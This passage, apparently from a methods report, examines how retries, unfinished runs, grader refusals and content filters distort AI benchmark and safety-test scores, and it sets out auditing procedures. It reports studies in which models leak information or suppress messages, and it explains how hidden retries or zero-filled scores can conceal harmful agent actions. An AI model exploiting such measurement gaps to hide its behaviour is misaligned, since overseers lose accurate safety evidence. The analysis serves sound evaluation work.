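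The approach of Kang and colleagues can give the correct score only if the testers can identify the cause of each error. Reusing the seed keeps the harness's random choices the same, but it usually does not reproduce a served model's answers, so the retry is still a new draw. This matters especially for their main measure, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in three attempts. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, an unwarranted fourth attempt raises the chance of solving a task from 65.7 to 76 percent.

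### Rules that treat systems differently

A benchmark can state one rule for all systems and still give some more attempts than others. *MathlibPR* (2026) tests whether models can predict which proposed changes to a mathematics library its maintainers will accept. If a plain language model returns invalid output, the harness shows it the error and lets it try again up to twice. The harness does not do this for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, although they can correct themselves within their single run. If each of a model's replies independently had a 10 percent chance of being invalid, allowing two retries would reduce its invalid answers to 0.1 percent.

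Agent programs may also retry failed model calls themselves. In *PAST-Bench*, one program repeats a failed call up to three times, another up to twice, and the benchmark adds no retries for a third. Suppose an episode needs 25 calls and 2 percent of calls fail at random. A program without retries would crash in about 40 percent of its episodes, while one with three retries per call would almost never crash. The strict scoring rule would then measure the programs' retry settings along with their abilities. This is fair if the test is meant to compare complete products, but misleading if readers think it compares how well the agents reason.

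Changing the limits between rounds can have a similar effect. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) measures how agents cope when their tools fail. Its final results include fault-free runs that finished under tighter limits in earlier rounds, whereas every run reported as unfinished had the full final limits. The paper correctly argues that keeping the earlier runs cannot inflate the number of unfinished runs, but it could reduce that number. If the researchers reran fault-free runs that had not finished, those runs had an extra chance to finish. For example, if each attempt independently had a 20 percent chance of not finishing, one rerun would cut the unfinished rate to 4 percent. Tool faults would then appear to do more damage than they did.

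### The runs behind one published ranking

Liu and colleagues give an unusually complete account of the runs behind a score. In version 1.0 of their benchmark, eight agents each had three scored runs on each of 32 tasks, or 768 in total. Another 427 runs, more than a third of the 1,195 they list, did not count toward the scores.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| API failure after all retries | 215 |
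| Cancelled because of infrastructure | 108 |
| Infrastructure error while running | 18 |
| Unclear error | 4 |
| Missing or faulty verifier result | 4 |
| Eligible, but not among the three most recent | 65 |
| Replaced by a continuation of the same run | 13 |

The researchers scored failures that the agent caused, including timeouts and running out of memory. After an API or infrastructure failure, they either started a new run or continued the old one with its history intact. Each continuation had a new eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 842 runs, 10 of the 91 continued runs took more than eight hours in total, which is longer than the rules normally allow.

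Nothing had gone wrong with the 65 eligible runs, so they need a closer look. They came from 49 of the 256 combinations of agent and task. For each combination, the researchers kept the three runs that finished last and published the one with the median reward. They state that the choice never depended on scores and that they scheduled replacements according to missing coverage and API availability. If so, the scheduling of new runs did not cause the omission of older ones to favour high or low scores.

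The same rule would bias the score if testers started extra runs after seeing low scores. Suppose an agent passes half of its runs on a task, and testers add a fourth run whenever the median of the first three is a failure. The new run replaces the oldest. Half of the time, the first three runs have a passing median and the testers stop. In the other half, the new median has a 25 percent chance of being a pass. The expected score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent instead of 50 percent.

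The effect on the published ranking would have been smaller, because only 19 percent of the combinations had extra runs. An agent's reward on the same task typically varied by 7 to 13 points between runs. If all 49 affected combinations had gained 13 points, the average score of the eight agents would have risen by about 2.5 points. That is less than the 6.5-point gap between the top two of these agents, but more than several of the gaps between lower-ranked ones.

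Choosing runs by finishing time can also introduce bias, even if nobody looks at the scores. If four runs start together, keeping the last three to finish removes the fastest. Suppose half of an agent's runs are quick and earn 20 points, while the others are slow and earn 40. The expected median is 30 points for three randomly chosen runs, but about 34 for the slowest three of four. Choosing by planned run number would avoid this. Comparing the 65 excluded runs with the retained runs of the same agents on the same tasks could show whether it happened here.

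Version 1.1 has a simpler rule, under which each agent's first run on a task counts. If an infrastructure or API failure stops that run, the researchers replace it with a run they specified in advance and use the new result, whatever it is, so they never choose among finished runs.

The provider's safety system stopped three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 because it classified their content as related to cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as failures, which gave the agent a score of 59.4 percent, compared with 65.6 percent on the other 29 tasks. Repeating the three runs until the safety system let them through would not have measured the service a customer receives. The provider's own coding tool normally passes such requests to another Claude model, but the researchers' set-up prevented this. Substituting Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks would have given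 a score of 65.2 percent.

### A hidden retry in the AgentRelBench harness

Testers can only apply a retry rule if they know about every retry in their software. Khurdi found that the harness underneath AgentRelBench, Khurdi's own measuring software, retried a whole item up to five times after any error, using a fresh seed each time and keeping only the last attempt. With the probabilities from the start of this section, these retries would raise a success rate of 30 percent to 42.8 percent, and the final result would not show that they had happened.

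On a safety test, the hidden retries could have removed the evidence of harm. In 16 runs of Mistral Small 24B on a task about reassigning cases, nine ended in an error after the model had already damaged the database. One of the other seven runs also damaged it, so the measured damage rate is 10 in 16, or 62.5 percent. If the harness had retried each error until a run finished without one, the expected rate would have been about 1 in 7, or 14 percent. The sample is small, but an error after a harmful action can't be treated as a missing result.

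Khurdi planned to rerun any combination of model and task in which more than 20 percent of runs had errors. This one and two others exceeded that limit, but Khurdi kept all three and disclosed the departure from the plan. Keeping this one was probably better than following the plan, which would have discarded all 16 runs, including the ten that damaged the database.

To fix the bug, Khurdi set the number of attempts to one and added a check that stops the program if a later version of the harness removes that setting. Khurdi argues that a hidden retry in runs collected before the fix would have disrupted the run numbering and caused a visible failure. Khurdi excluded two pilot runs that had failed in this way.

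One other retry remained. The software that calls the model tries each call up to three times before giving up. Khurdi judged this harmless for three reasons:

- The repeated call happens within one run, so the agent doesn't get to start the task again.
- If all three calls fail, the harness still records the run as an error.
- The harness never compares several answers and keeps the best.

The reasoning is sound for a call that returned nothing because the network failed. Khurdi cautions that the model may produce different text on the repeated call and that the harness doesn't record how often it repeats calls. The harness also repeats calls after any kind of error. If the model's output caused some of those errors, repeating the call would give the model another chance, and nobody could see how often this happened.

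### A procedure for deciding what to rerun

The following procedure combines the strengths of these rules. It separates the decision about what went wrong from any knowledge of the score.

1. Before the run, write down which causes justify a retry, how many retries are allowed in total across all layers of the software, and what happens when the cause remains unclear. Apply the same rules to every system.
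2. After the run, select every attempt with signs of a fault, including those that passed. Remove the score, the final answer and the system's name from the records.
3. Give these records to a person or program that did not see the scores. Include the error message, the time, the use of memory and disk, the agent's last commands, and any faults in other attempts at the same time.
4. If the fault occurred before the agent started work, approve a retry.
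5. If the agent had started, look for evidence of an outside cause, such as a provider outage or a machine failure that also stopped other attempts. Approve a retry only if such evidence exists and the agent's actions did not cause the fault.
6. If the agent exhausted its budget, broke the required format, refused, or damaged its own environment, keep the result. If it had already done something harmful, count the harm even if a later network fault justifies a retry.
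7. Run the approved retries with the same item, settings and harness seed. Use the new result whatever it is, and keep the old record.

A program can make most of these decisions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a single function that takes facts such as the type of error, the number of earlier retries and the elapsed time, and returns one action. Testers can check such a function against a table of examples before the run. The published function also uses the model family, which is useful in a product, but testers should leave it out when comparing models.

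The cause of a crash can be ambiguous even when the score is hidden. For example, the agent's file search and the faulty kernel both contributed to DeepSeek's kernel crash. A retry on the same machine might crash again, or succeed only because the agent happened to search elsewhere. The fairest solution is to repair the kernel and rerun that item for every system in the comparison, including those that passed.

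## Scoring the items that never finished

Some attempts may never produce a result, however many retries are allowed. The testers might run out of money, a provider might keep rejecting the same request, or an item might end in an error on every try. The testers then have to score the test with some results missing, and the right way to do so depends on why they are missing.

### Three kinds of missing result

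Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

| Name | The chance that a result goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Is the same for every attempt | A provider rejects all new requests for ten minutes while the harness works through the items in shuffled order |
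| Missing at random | Depends only on facts recorded for every item, such as its category | A file server used only by the chemistry items fails, and half of them, chosen by chance, never start |
| Missing not at random | Depends on the result, even among items that look alike in the records | Agents that take a wrong approach tend to use up the memory, and the tester's software logs the crash as a network fault |

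The name "missing at random" is confusing because the loss is random only among items with the same recorded features. If chemistry items are harder than the others and more likely to be lost, leaving out the lost items raises the score. The tester can correct for this because the remaining chemistry items are a fair sample of the lost ones. When results are missing not at random, the finished items are not a fair sample of the lost ones, even within a category.

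The scores alone can't show which case applies. Testers need the same evidence about causes that they use to decide on retries.

### The error from leaving unfinished items out

For each planned attempt, let *F* be 1 if it finished and 0 if an outside fault stopped it. Let *S* be 1 if it passed, or would have passed without the fault, and 0 otherwise. If the agent wrecked its own attempt, the attempt counts as finished, with *S* = 0. The true score is E[*S*], where E is the average over all planned attempts. A tester who leaves out the unfinished attempts publishes E[*FS*]/E[*F*], the share of finished attempts that passed.

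The covariance of *F* and *S* measures how strongly finishing and succeeding go together:

Cov(*F*, *S*) = E[*FS*] − E[*F*]E[*S*].

Dividing by E[*F*] gives the error in the published score:

E[*FS*]/E[*F*] − E[*S*] = Cov(*F*, *S*)/E[*F*].

The earlier hypothetical test had 120 quick items with a 70 percent success rate and 80 slow ones with a 20 percent success rate. Suppose every quick item finishes, but random faults stop half of the slow ones. On average, 84 quick items and 8 slow ones finish and pass, so E[*FS*] is 92/200, or 0.46. The share that finished is 0.8 and the true score is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06. The error is 0.06/0.8, or 7.5 percentage points, and the published score is 57.5 percent instead of 50.

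Counting the unfinished items as failures can only lower the score, whereas leaving them out can shift it in either direction. The score is too low by the share of planned attempts that would have passed but never finished. In the example, this is 8 of 200, so the score falls to 46 percent.

### Why interruptions remove long tasks

Random faults are more likely to stop long attempts than short ones, and the difference can be large. If crashes occur at a constant average rate of one every five hours, an attempt that needs *T* hours finishes with probability *e*^(−*T*/5). Without checkpoints, every new attempt starts from the beginning.

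| Length of task | Finishes on one attempt | Finishes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 99% |
| 5 hours | 37% | 75% |
| 10 hours | 13.5% | 35% |
| 20 hours | 2% | 5% |

Suppose half of the tasks take one hour and have an 80 percent success rate, while the other half take ten hours and have a 30 percent success rate. A complete run would score 55 percent on average. Leaving out unfinished tasks raises the expected score to 73 percent with one attempt per task, and it is still 67 percent with three. Counting unfinished tasks as failures lowers it to 35 percent with one attempt and 45 percent with three. A ten-hour task needs more than seven attempts on average to finish, so resuming from checkpoints takes less compute than retrying.

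The same arithmetic applies to faults in single API calls. If 0.5 percent of calls fail permanently, an attempt with 10 calls finishes 95 percent of the time, and one with 200 calls finishes 37 percent of the time.

Losing long attempts can also lower the score. In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran agents three times on each of 146 problems in analysing biological tissue data. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 26 percent of its single-step runs and 50 percent of those with six or more steps, apparently because it used the extra steps to explore the data. If a fault had removed all its runs of four or more steps, its success rate would have fallen from 39 to 36 percent.

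### ARC Prize's incomplete runs of o3 and o4-mini

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a test with many missing results. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In April 2025 it tested two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, where the models reason for longer, they often timed out or failed to respond.

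On one ARC-AGI-1 test set of 100 tasks, o3 at high effort returned answers to 37, and 82 percent of those were correct. ARC Prize found two signs that these 37 tasks were not a fair sample. Early answers were more often correct than later ones, and models running at lower effort were less likely to solve the tasks that o3 at high effort left unanswered. ARC Prize therefore kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard, but published them with a warning that they were unrepresentative.

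The table shows how much the missing answers could affect the score. The lower figure is the score if all of them were wrong, and the upper figure is the score if all were right.

| Model, effort and test | Returned | Correct among those returned | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high, ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | 30% | 93% |
| o4-mini, high, ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | 26% | 97% |
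| o3, medium, ARC-AGI-1 | 93 of 100 | 57% | 53% | 60% |
| o3, high, ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | 1% | 88% |
| o4-mini, high, ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | 2% | 92% |

At medium effort, o3 failed to return seven answers on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize counted these as wrong and published a score of 53 percent. This was reasonable because seven missing answers can change the score by at most seven points. At high effort, the missing answers could change the score by up to 63 points.

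The scoring rule also determines which model scores higher at high effort. On ARC-AGI-1, o4-mini leads o3 by 89 to 82 percent if missing answers are left out, but o3 leads by 30 to 26 percent if they count as wrong. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, leaving them out would have given o4-mini 18 percent, about six times the best score at lower effort, based on two correct answers.

ARC Prize describes the high-effort percentages as at best an upper bound. This assumes that the models would have done no better on the missing tasks than on the returned ones. The two warning signs make that assumption plausible. If it holds, the range for o3 on ARC-AGI-1 narrows to 30–82 percent.

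The medium-effort results allow a rough estimate within that range. ARC Prize observed that on tasks completed at both settings, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers. If medium effort also solved about 30 of the 37 returned tasks, it must have solved about 23 of the other 63. High effort would then score around 53 percent if it did equally well on those 63, and more if the extra reasoning helped.

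### Testing whether a loss was harmless

Testers often argue that their missing results don't matter because the failures were unrelated to the outcomes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed reasons for this view. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how often 23 models act in ways their users would disapprove of, such as leaking information or suppressing a message. It used 11 simulated work settings and varied the instructions and circumstances to see which changed the models' behaviour. About 6 percent of the samples failed, and a further 1 percent succeeded only after an automatic retry.

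The researchers say such failures could bias the results in two ways. The model might take an action that crashes the environment, or failures might occur at random times and so interrupt more of the longer transcripts, which may tend to have different outcomes. They scanned the error messages and found that more than 95 percent of the failures came from external infrastructure, such as the step that fetches a model's API key. The failures also came in bursts, during which every new run failed, so the researchers expect that most occurred before the model had produced any output.

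A failure at that point can't depend on what the model did, but it can depend on which model was being tested, since an outage affects whatever is scheduled at the time. The results would then be missing at random, and the analysis largely accounts for this by fitting a separate baseline for each combination of model and setting.

The published counts allow an estimate of how much the failures without a clear external cause could matter. The study reports 628,653 samples, with disapproved behaviour in 21.1 percent. If these are the samples that finished, about 40,000 others failed, of which at most about 2,000 had no clear external cause. Even if all 2,000 had involved disapproved behaviour, the overall rate would rise only to 21.4 percent. Without assuming anything about the 40,000, the rate could be anywhere from 19.8 to 25.8 percent.

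The second check is whether settings with more disapproved behaviour lost more samples. The researchers deliberately sampled some combinations more than others, so most counts can't be compared. But Llama 4 Maverick has nearly equal counts in three versions of an email-assistant scenario, which suggests that the researchers planned the same number for each:

| Version | Finished samples | Disapproved behaviour |
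|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8,737 | 5% |
| First leak | 8,724 | 33% |
| Second leak | 8,719 | 13% |

If one in twenty attempts with disapproved behaviour had crashed, the first leak version would have about 130 fewer finished samples than the alert version, but it has 13 fewer. This comparison covers only one model and one scenario, but it supports the researchers' argument.

The argument is weakest where the behaviour is rare. GPT-5 showed no disapproved behaviour in ten of the eleven settings, which had 5,309 samples in total. At the average failure rate, about 340 more samples would be missing from those settings. If the 5 percent of missing samples with no clear external cause had all involved disapproved behaviour, the true rate would be about 0.3 percent instead of zero. That hardly affects the study's conclusions about what influences behaviour, but it would matter to someone who wanted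 to show that a serious action never happens.

The gap was much larger when Buchanan and colleagues analysed Terminal-Bench in November 2026. Their breakdown of how attempts ended included only passes, completed wrong answers and timeouts. They excluded about 27 percent of attempts, some of which ended in authentication errors or set-up timeouts, which an agent can hardly cause. Others ended in sandbox crashes, which an agent can cause. The researchers found that the reference solutions or the agents reached the memory or disk limits on some tasks.

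Suppose half of the kept attempts had passed and timeouts made up 52 percent of the failures. If agents had caused a third of the excluded errors, the corrected pass rate would be about 45 percent, and timeouts would make up 42 percent of the failures. The paper describes this filter only for the breakdown of failures, so the headline scores may not be affected. A count of the excluded errors by type and by agent would show how much the filter changes the breakdown.

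### Refusals by graders and content filters

A result can also go missing after the tested system has finished, if the grading model refuses to grade it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 models used as graders gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded. In one task, the grader had to choose which of two passages was more relevant to a question about COVID-19. On the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

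Of the 1,000 requests to Sonnet, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 an answer the software could not read. Counting the refusals as unreadable answers would have suggested that Sonnet broke the required format 41.7 percent of the time. Among the requests it did not refuse, the rate was 22.4 percent.

Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that these verdicts are "not missing at random", because the grader is most likely to refuse sensitive topics. Rewording a request could also change whether Sonnet answered. The refusals left 130 of 500 pairs of verdicts undecided, so Sonnet could have agreed with itself anywhere from 48.6 to 74.6 percent of the time.

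The researchers also compared the three Claude models using only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. Each model's result changed by less than one percentage point. This comparison answers the objection that the models had graded different items, but it can't show how Sonnet would have judged the items it refused.

On a safety test, a grader's refusals could hide the worst outputs. Suppose a system gives 100 replies, 20 of them harmful, and the grader refuses to assess ten, including eight of the harmful ones. If the harness leaves out ungraded replies, it reports a harm rate of 12 in 90, or 13 percent, instead of 20 percent.

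Content filters cause a similar loss earlier in the process. Providers use them to block requests or replies on dangerous subjects, which are often the subjects a safety test covers. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, the filter blocks 40 of them, and the model solves 24 of the other 60. Leaving out the blocked tasks gives a score of 40 percent, and counting them as failures gives 24 percent. The second figure correctly describes what an ordinary customer can achieve through the filtered service. Without the filter, the model could score anywhere from 24 to 64 percent, and testers need unfiltered access to narrow that range.

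If the test consists of harmful requests, a blocked request is a success for the service. Suppose the filter blocks 40 of 100 requests and the model complies with 12 of the rest. The service complies with 12 percent of harmful requests, but leaving out the blocked ones would raise the figure to 20 percent. The filtered test is again a poor measure of the model itself, which might have complied with anywhere from 12 to 52 of the requests without the filter.

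By default, Inspect continues an item after a filtered reply and grades whatever the agent produced. The `fail_on_refusal` setting described earlier makes Inspect treat the filtered reply as an error, which can remove the most sensitive items from the average.

Testers also need software that recognises refusals from every provider. Bellibatlu and colleagues list several labels, including "refusal" from Anthropic, "content_filter" from services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" from Google. A harness that checked for only one of these would misclassify the other providers' refusals and report none for them.

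### Comparing the scoring rules

The 200-item example shows how much scores can differ between the possible rules. All 120 quick items finish, with 84 passes. Half of the 80 slow items finish, with 8 passes, and random faults stop the other 40. A complete run would score 50 percent on average.

| Rule | Result | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unfinished items out | 57.5% | Finishing is unrelated to success |
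| Count them as failures | 46% | None of them would have passed, or finishing is part of the task |
| Grade the partial state (here, 4 of the 40 are already solved) | 48% | The work left behind is what the test is meant to measure |
| Report lower and upper bounds | 46% to 66% | Always, but the range may be too wide to be useful |
| Weight by the chance of finishing | 50% | Recorded features explain which items finished |
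| Withhold the score | None | No figure would be misleading, but readers learn only the coverage |

Harness settings can apply one of these rules without the tester choosing it. Inspect's `fail_on_error` setting stops the evaluation at the first item error by default. If a tester sets it to 0.1, the run continues until more than 10 percent of the items have failed. According to the UK AI Security Institute, failed items receive no score and Inspect displays a warning. A 200-item run can therefore finish with the status "success" and 20 items missing, so the lower and upper bounds are 10 points apart.

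The `--incomplete-action error` option described earlier can have the same effect, and the items it closes are likely to be the long ones.

SpatialBench shows how leaving items out can change a ranking. Each model had 438 runs, but the paper's table of success by number of steps covers fewer. Multiplying each success rate in that table by the number of runs it covers gives each model's passes, and dividing the total by 438 reproduces every published accuracy, so the runs missing from the table count as failures in the headline scores.

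| Model | Runs missing from the table | Counted as failures (published) | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 38.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 28.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 | 27.4% | 28.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 102 | 24.7% | 32.1% |
| Grok 4 | 95 | 22.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 127 | 20.1% | 28.3% |

If the missing runs were left out, Grok 4.1 would rise from fifth place to third and GPT-5.1 would fall from fourth to last. The counts don't show what happened in those runs. Workman and colleagues report that 119 runs reached the 100-step limit, all of them unsuccessful runs by Grok models, which may explain part of the gap. Such runs are agent failures and belong in the score. But if Gemini's 127 missing runs were all due to provider faults, its score could lie anywhere between 20 and 49 percent, and its last place would be little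 evidence that it performs worst.

Stenstrom and colleagues found the same sensitivity in IB², their test of office tasks, where leaving failed responses out of the calculation changed how the systems ranked.

Grading the partial state is fair when the result of a task is something the agent leaves behind, such as a repaired program. This can matter because some of the agents that timed out in Buchanan and colleagues' study had already solved the task. Inspect can grade the partial state with `score_on_error`, but the scorer must be able to handle an incomplete record. If it can't, the item gets no score, so one run may grade some interrupted items and leave out others.

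Partial grading can give the wrong answer when doing nothing looks like a result. In one setting in *Propensity Inference*, the model misbehaves by failing to send an email, and in others by leaking information. An attempt that crashed at the start would look like misbehaviour in the email setting and good behaviour in the leak settings. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting failed samples as neither.

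Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, combine several rules in one procedure. They gave 15 models 24 everyday, office and technical tasks under varying conditions, for 1,080 attempts in total. Before the main runs, they checked that an agent which stopped immediately would not pass any task. Their rules for incomplete attempts were as follows:

- If the agent exhausts its budget, gets stuck or replies without using a tool, grade the final state and include the result.
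- If the infrastructure fails, run the attempt once more with the same seed and keep both records.
- If there is still nothing to grade, report a lower bound that counts the attempt as a failure and an upper bound that counts it as a success.

They also based the time limits on the slowest model, so that slow hardware would not cause tasks to fail. No attempt reached a time limit and every attempt was graded, so they never needed the bounds.

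Zhu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to attempts that finish without reaching the part of interest. In one condition, a tool gives an ambiguous reply the first time an agent tries a particular operation. Only 310 of the 360 attempts reached that operation. The researchers keep all 360 in the main comparison because reaching the operation depends on the agent, so dropping the other 50 would leave a different selection of attempts for each model.

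Weighting uses the finished items to stand in for similar unfinished ones. In the 200-item example, half of the slow items finished, so each counts twice, and the score is (84 + 2 × 8)/200, or 50 percent. The method needs finished items in every group, and the result is imprecise when there are few. Only about one in seven of the ten-hour tasks above would finish on a single attempt, so each finished one would count more than seven times. Weighting also can't correct the bias that arises when an agent's failing approaches crash more often than its successful ones, unless the records distinguish the two kinds of approach.

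Lower and upper bounds need no assumption about the missing results, and the gap between them equals the share of missing items. One system is certainly ahead of another on the test only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. Even then, the scores are subject to the usual random variation. When the bounds are too wide, a tester can add an assumption and state it, as in the narrower range for o3.

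Withholding a score makes sense if the missing items could change the conclusion and the tester can't run them. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of API credit while testing two graders on a task with 260 requests. Sonnet had completed 44, which left 17 usable items, and Opus had completed 170, which left 80. Their software required at least 100 usable items, so it reported no score for either model. They added this minimum to their plan after the first full set of results, so it was not entirely independent of the data. But a rule based on coverage is much harder to misuse than a decision made after looking at the score.

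### When counting as failure hides danger

As the earlier examples of hacking and refusal tests showed, counting an unfinished item as a failure is not always cautious. The cautious choice is the outcome that counts most against the tester's claim:

| Claim | Cautious way to count an unfinished item |
|---|---|
| The agent can do this job | It failed |
| The system can't carry out this dangerous task | It succeeded |
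| The system refuses harmful requests | It complied |
| The system rarely damages its environment | It caused damage |

Software often records harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so filling in missing scores with zeros counts every crash as safe behaviour. The effect is greatest for rare events. Suppose 1,000 attempts include 5 with observed damage and 60 that never finished. Counting the 60 as harmless gives a rate of 0.5 percent, and leaving them out gives almost the same figure. If all 60 caused damage, the true rate would be 6.5 percent. The tester would need to examine the unfinished attempts before relying on the lower figure.

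A technical fault can also make a system look harmless by preventing it from acting. In *AGIBenchmark*, the small model Nemotron 3 Nano 4B completed none of the 24 standard tasks. Of its 72 attempts across all conditions, 64 ended with a text reply that called no tool. In 60 of these, the model had written a tool call in a format that the server software did not recognise. Zhu and colleagues disclosed the cause and counted these attempts as failures, which is correct for comparing the configurations they tested. If the tasks had been dangerous, the score of zero would have been falsely reassuring, because someone else could run the model with software that recognises its format.

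Passes on a test of dangerous ability are informative even when much of the test is unfinished. In ARC Prize's run, o3 at high effort solved about 30 of the 100 tasks, and its score could only have risen if the other 63 had finished. If a developer had promised safeguards for any system that scored 25 percent on a dangerous-ability test, a result like this would be enough to require them. If the threshold were 50 percent, the developer would have to finish the run or apply the safeguards anyway.

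## Auditing and documenting a resumed run

Testers can apply these scoring rules only if they know which items the run scored and under what conditions. A resumed run can score the wrong items or use the wrong conditions and still leave a log that looks complete, so someone should audit the run before publishing its score. The auditor should decide which results count before calculating any rate, because seeing the rate could influence that decision.

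In a hypothetical test of harmful behaviour, an agent attempts each of 400 tasks once, and the test measures how often it does something harmful. The data file lists the tasks by category, and the harness matches old results to tasks by row number. The run stops after row 250. During the break, a maintainer moves the last 12 tasks to the top of the file. The restarted harness runs rows 251 to 400 and reports 400 results.

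### Comparing the manifest with the items scored

A *manifest* is a list, fixed before the run, of every item and setting that the run should cover. The auditor computes a content hash for each item in the manifest and each item in the results, then compares the two sets of hashes. In the example, the results contain only 388 distinct items because matching by position caused the same fault as in the earlier reshuffled run. The old items 239 to 250 moved into rows 251 to 262 and ran twice, while the 12 items now at the top never ran.

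Counting results would not reveal this. The Inspect framework records the numbers of planned and completed items, and both would be 400 in a run like this. The UK AI Security Institute tells users to confirm that a log's status is "success" before they analyse it, but this run would have that status too.

Inspect's documented fields for each item include the prompt, answer options, target and setup script. They don't include a content hash, but an auditor can compute one from these fields afterwards. The log lists any attached files but not their contents, so the auditor would need a separate record of those.

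The manifest also shows that all 12 missing items come from the end of the file, which holds the fraud tasks, so the other 388 are not a random sample of the test.

### Choosing between duplicate results

Twelve items now have two valid results each, and the testers need a rule for choosing between them. Suppose three of the first results are harmful, and one of the second results is harmful, on a different item.

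| Rule | Harmful results | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first valid result | 42 of 388 | 10.8% |
| Keep the last valid result | 40 of 388 | 10.3% |
| Average the two | 41 of 388 | 10.6% |
| Count the item as harmful if either result was | 43 of 388 | 11.1% |
| Count it as harmless if either result was | 39 of 388 | 10.1% |

A tester who picks a rule after seeing this table can move the rate by a point. Keeping the first valid result is usually the safest choice, because nobody could have known that result when deciding whether to run the item again. Averaging uses more of the data and is fair if the duplication was an accident, as it was here. If someone reran items because of their results, averaging corrects only part of the bias. The manifest should state the chosen rule and define "valid" so that a first attempt ended by a network fault does not count.

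Keeping the duplicates would give a rate of 43 out of 400, or 10.75 percent, almost the same as under the first rule. This coincidence shows that a plausible total is not evidence that the run was sound.

### Comparing settings across segments

The auditor next compares everything that a plan hash would cover, such as the model, route, prompts and scorer, between the two segments. Inspect's logs contain much of this, including package versions, the code's revision and the address of the model service. Three fields deserve particular attention:

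- `dirty` shows whether the code had uncommitted changes. If it did, the revision number does not fully identify the code that ran.
- `config_updates` lists settings that an operator changed during the run, with the author and time. Inspect can also calculate the settings in force at the end, but earlier items may have run under different ones. Each item's own record gives the token, message and time limits that applied to it.
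- `model_fallbacks` shows whether another model took over some calls within an item. A run can therefore mix two models even if its settings never changed.

In the example, the model version, provider, harness and scorer are the same in both segments. Only the order of the data file differs, and this difference did not alter any prompt, so the auditor can combine the segments.

The 12 duplicated items ran in both segments, so they also allow a small check for changes between segments. Eight gave the same result both times. The other four changed, three in one direction and one in the other, which chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.63 in an exact test). With so few items, the check would detect only a drastic change.

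### Comparing retried with unretried items

The run retried 30 items after errors, and none of those items were among the duplicates. Six of the 30 (20 percent) gave a harmful result, compared with 36 of the other 358 (10.1 percent).

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, measures how surprising this difference is. If the 42 harmful results were scattered at random over the 388 items, the 30 retried items would contain 3.2 of them on average. They would contain six or more about 9 percent of the time and none, which is less likely than exactly six, about 3 percent of the time. Adding these two probabilities gives a *p*-value of 0.12.

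This is only weak evidence for or against a difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percentage point lower to 27 points higher among retried items. Even if the true harm rate were twice as high among retried items, a test with 30 retries would miss the difference more than half the time.

A clear difference would not prove bias either. Suppose the provider's outage happened while the harness was running the cybercrime tasks, so all 30 retried items belong to that category. Among the unretried items, 20 of 100 cybercrime tasks and 16 of 258 other tasks gave harmful results. The rate for cybercrime tasks is then 20 percent with or without a retry, and the category explains the whole difference.

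The more important limitation is that the test uses only the replacement attempts, but retries hide harm if the discarded attempts were harmful. If all 24 harmless retries had replaced harmful attempts, the rate would be 66 of 388, or 17 percent, rather than 10.8 percent. The auditor should therefore read the 30 discarded records, which are much better evidence than any comparison of rates. In the example, 28 of them ended before the model's first reply. An outage stopped the other two later, and neither contains a harmful act.

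### Bounds and the decision

The 12 missing items could all have been harmless or all harmful, so the rate for the full test lies between 10.5 percent (42 of 400) and 13.5 percent (54 of 400). These bounds cover only the 400 planned attempts, and an estimate of how the agent behaves on similar tasks also has to include sampling error. AI 800-3, a publication from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. With sampling error included, the 388 finished items alone give a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 14 percent.

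The auditor can now recommend one of three decisions:

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Accept the run | The settings match, and no outcome of the missing items would change the conclusion |
| Complete the run | The missing items can still run under the original plan |
| Restart the run | A change between segments could have affected the results, or nobody can establish which result belongs to which item |

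Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards if the measured rate on this test reaches 15 percent. Both bounds are below that, so the missing items can't change the conclusion. They could if the threshold were 12 percent, because six harmful results among the 12 missing items would be enough to reach it.

Running 12 items costs about 3 percent as much as running all 400, so the testers should normally complete the run even when the conclusion looks safe. In the example they can't, because the provider has withdrawn the model version and running the 12 items on its successor would create a mixed run. They therefore accept the run and publish the bounds.

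The case for accepting would be weaker if the promise were about the agent's behaviour on such tasks in general. At the upper bound of 13.5 percent, sampling error alone would allow a rate of up to about 17 percent.

### Comparing two models on their shared items

Missing items cause a further problem when a report compares models. Suppose the testers ran a second model, B, on the same 400 items, and it finished 350, with 28 harmful results. Its rate is 8.0 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for the first model, A.

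The two models finished different items, however. They have 340 in common:

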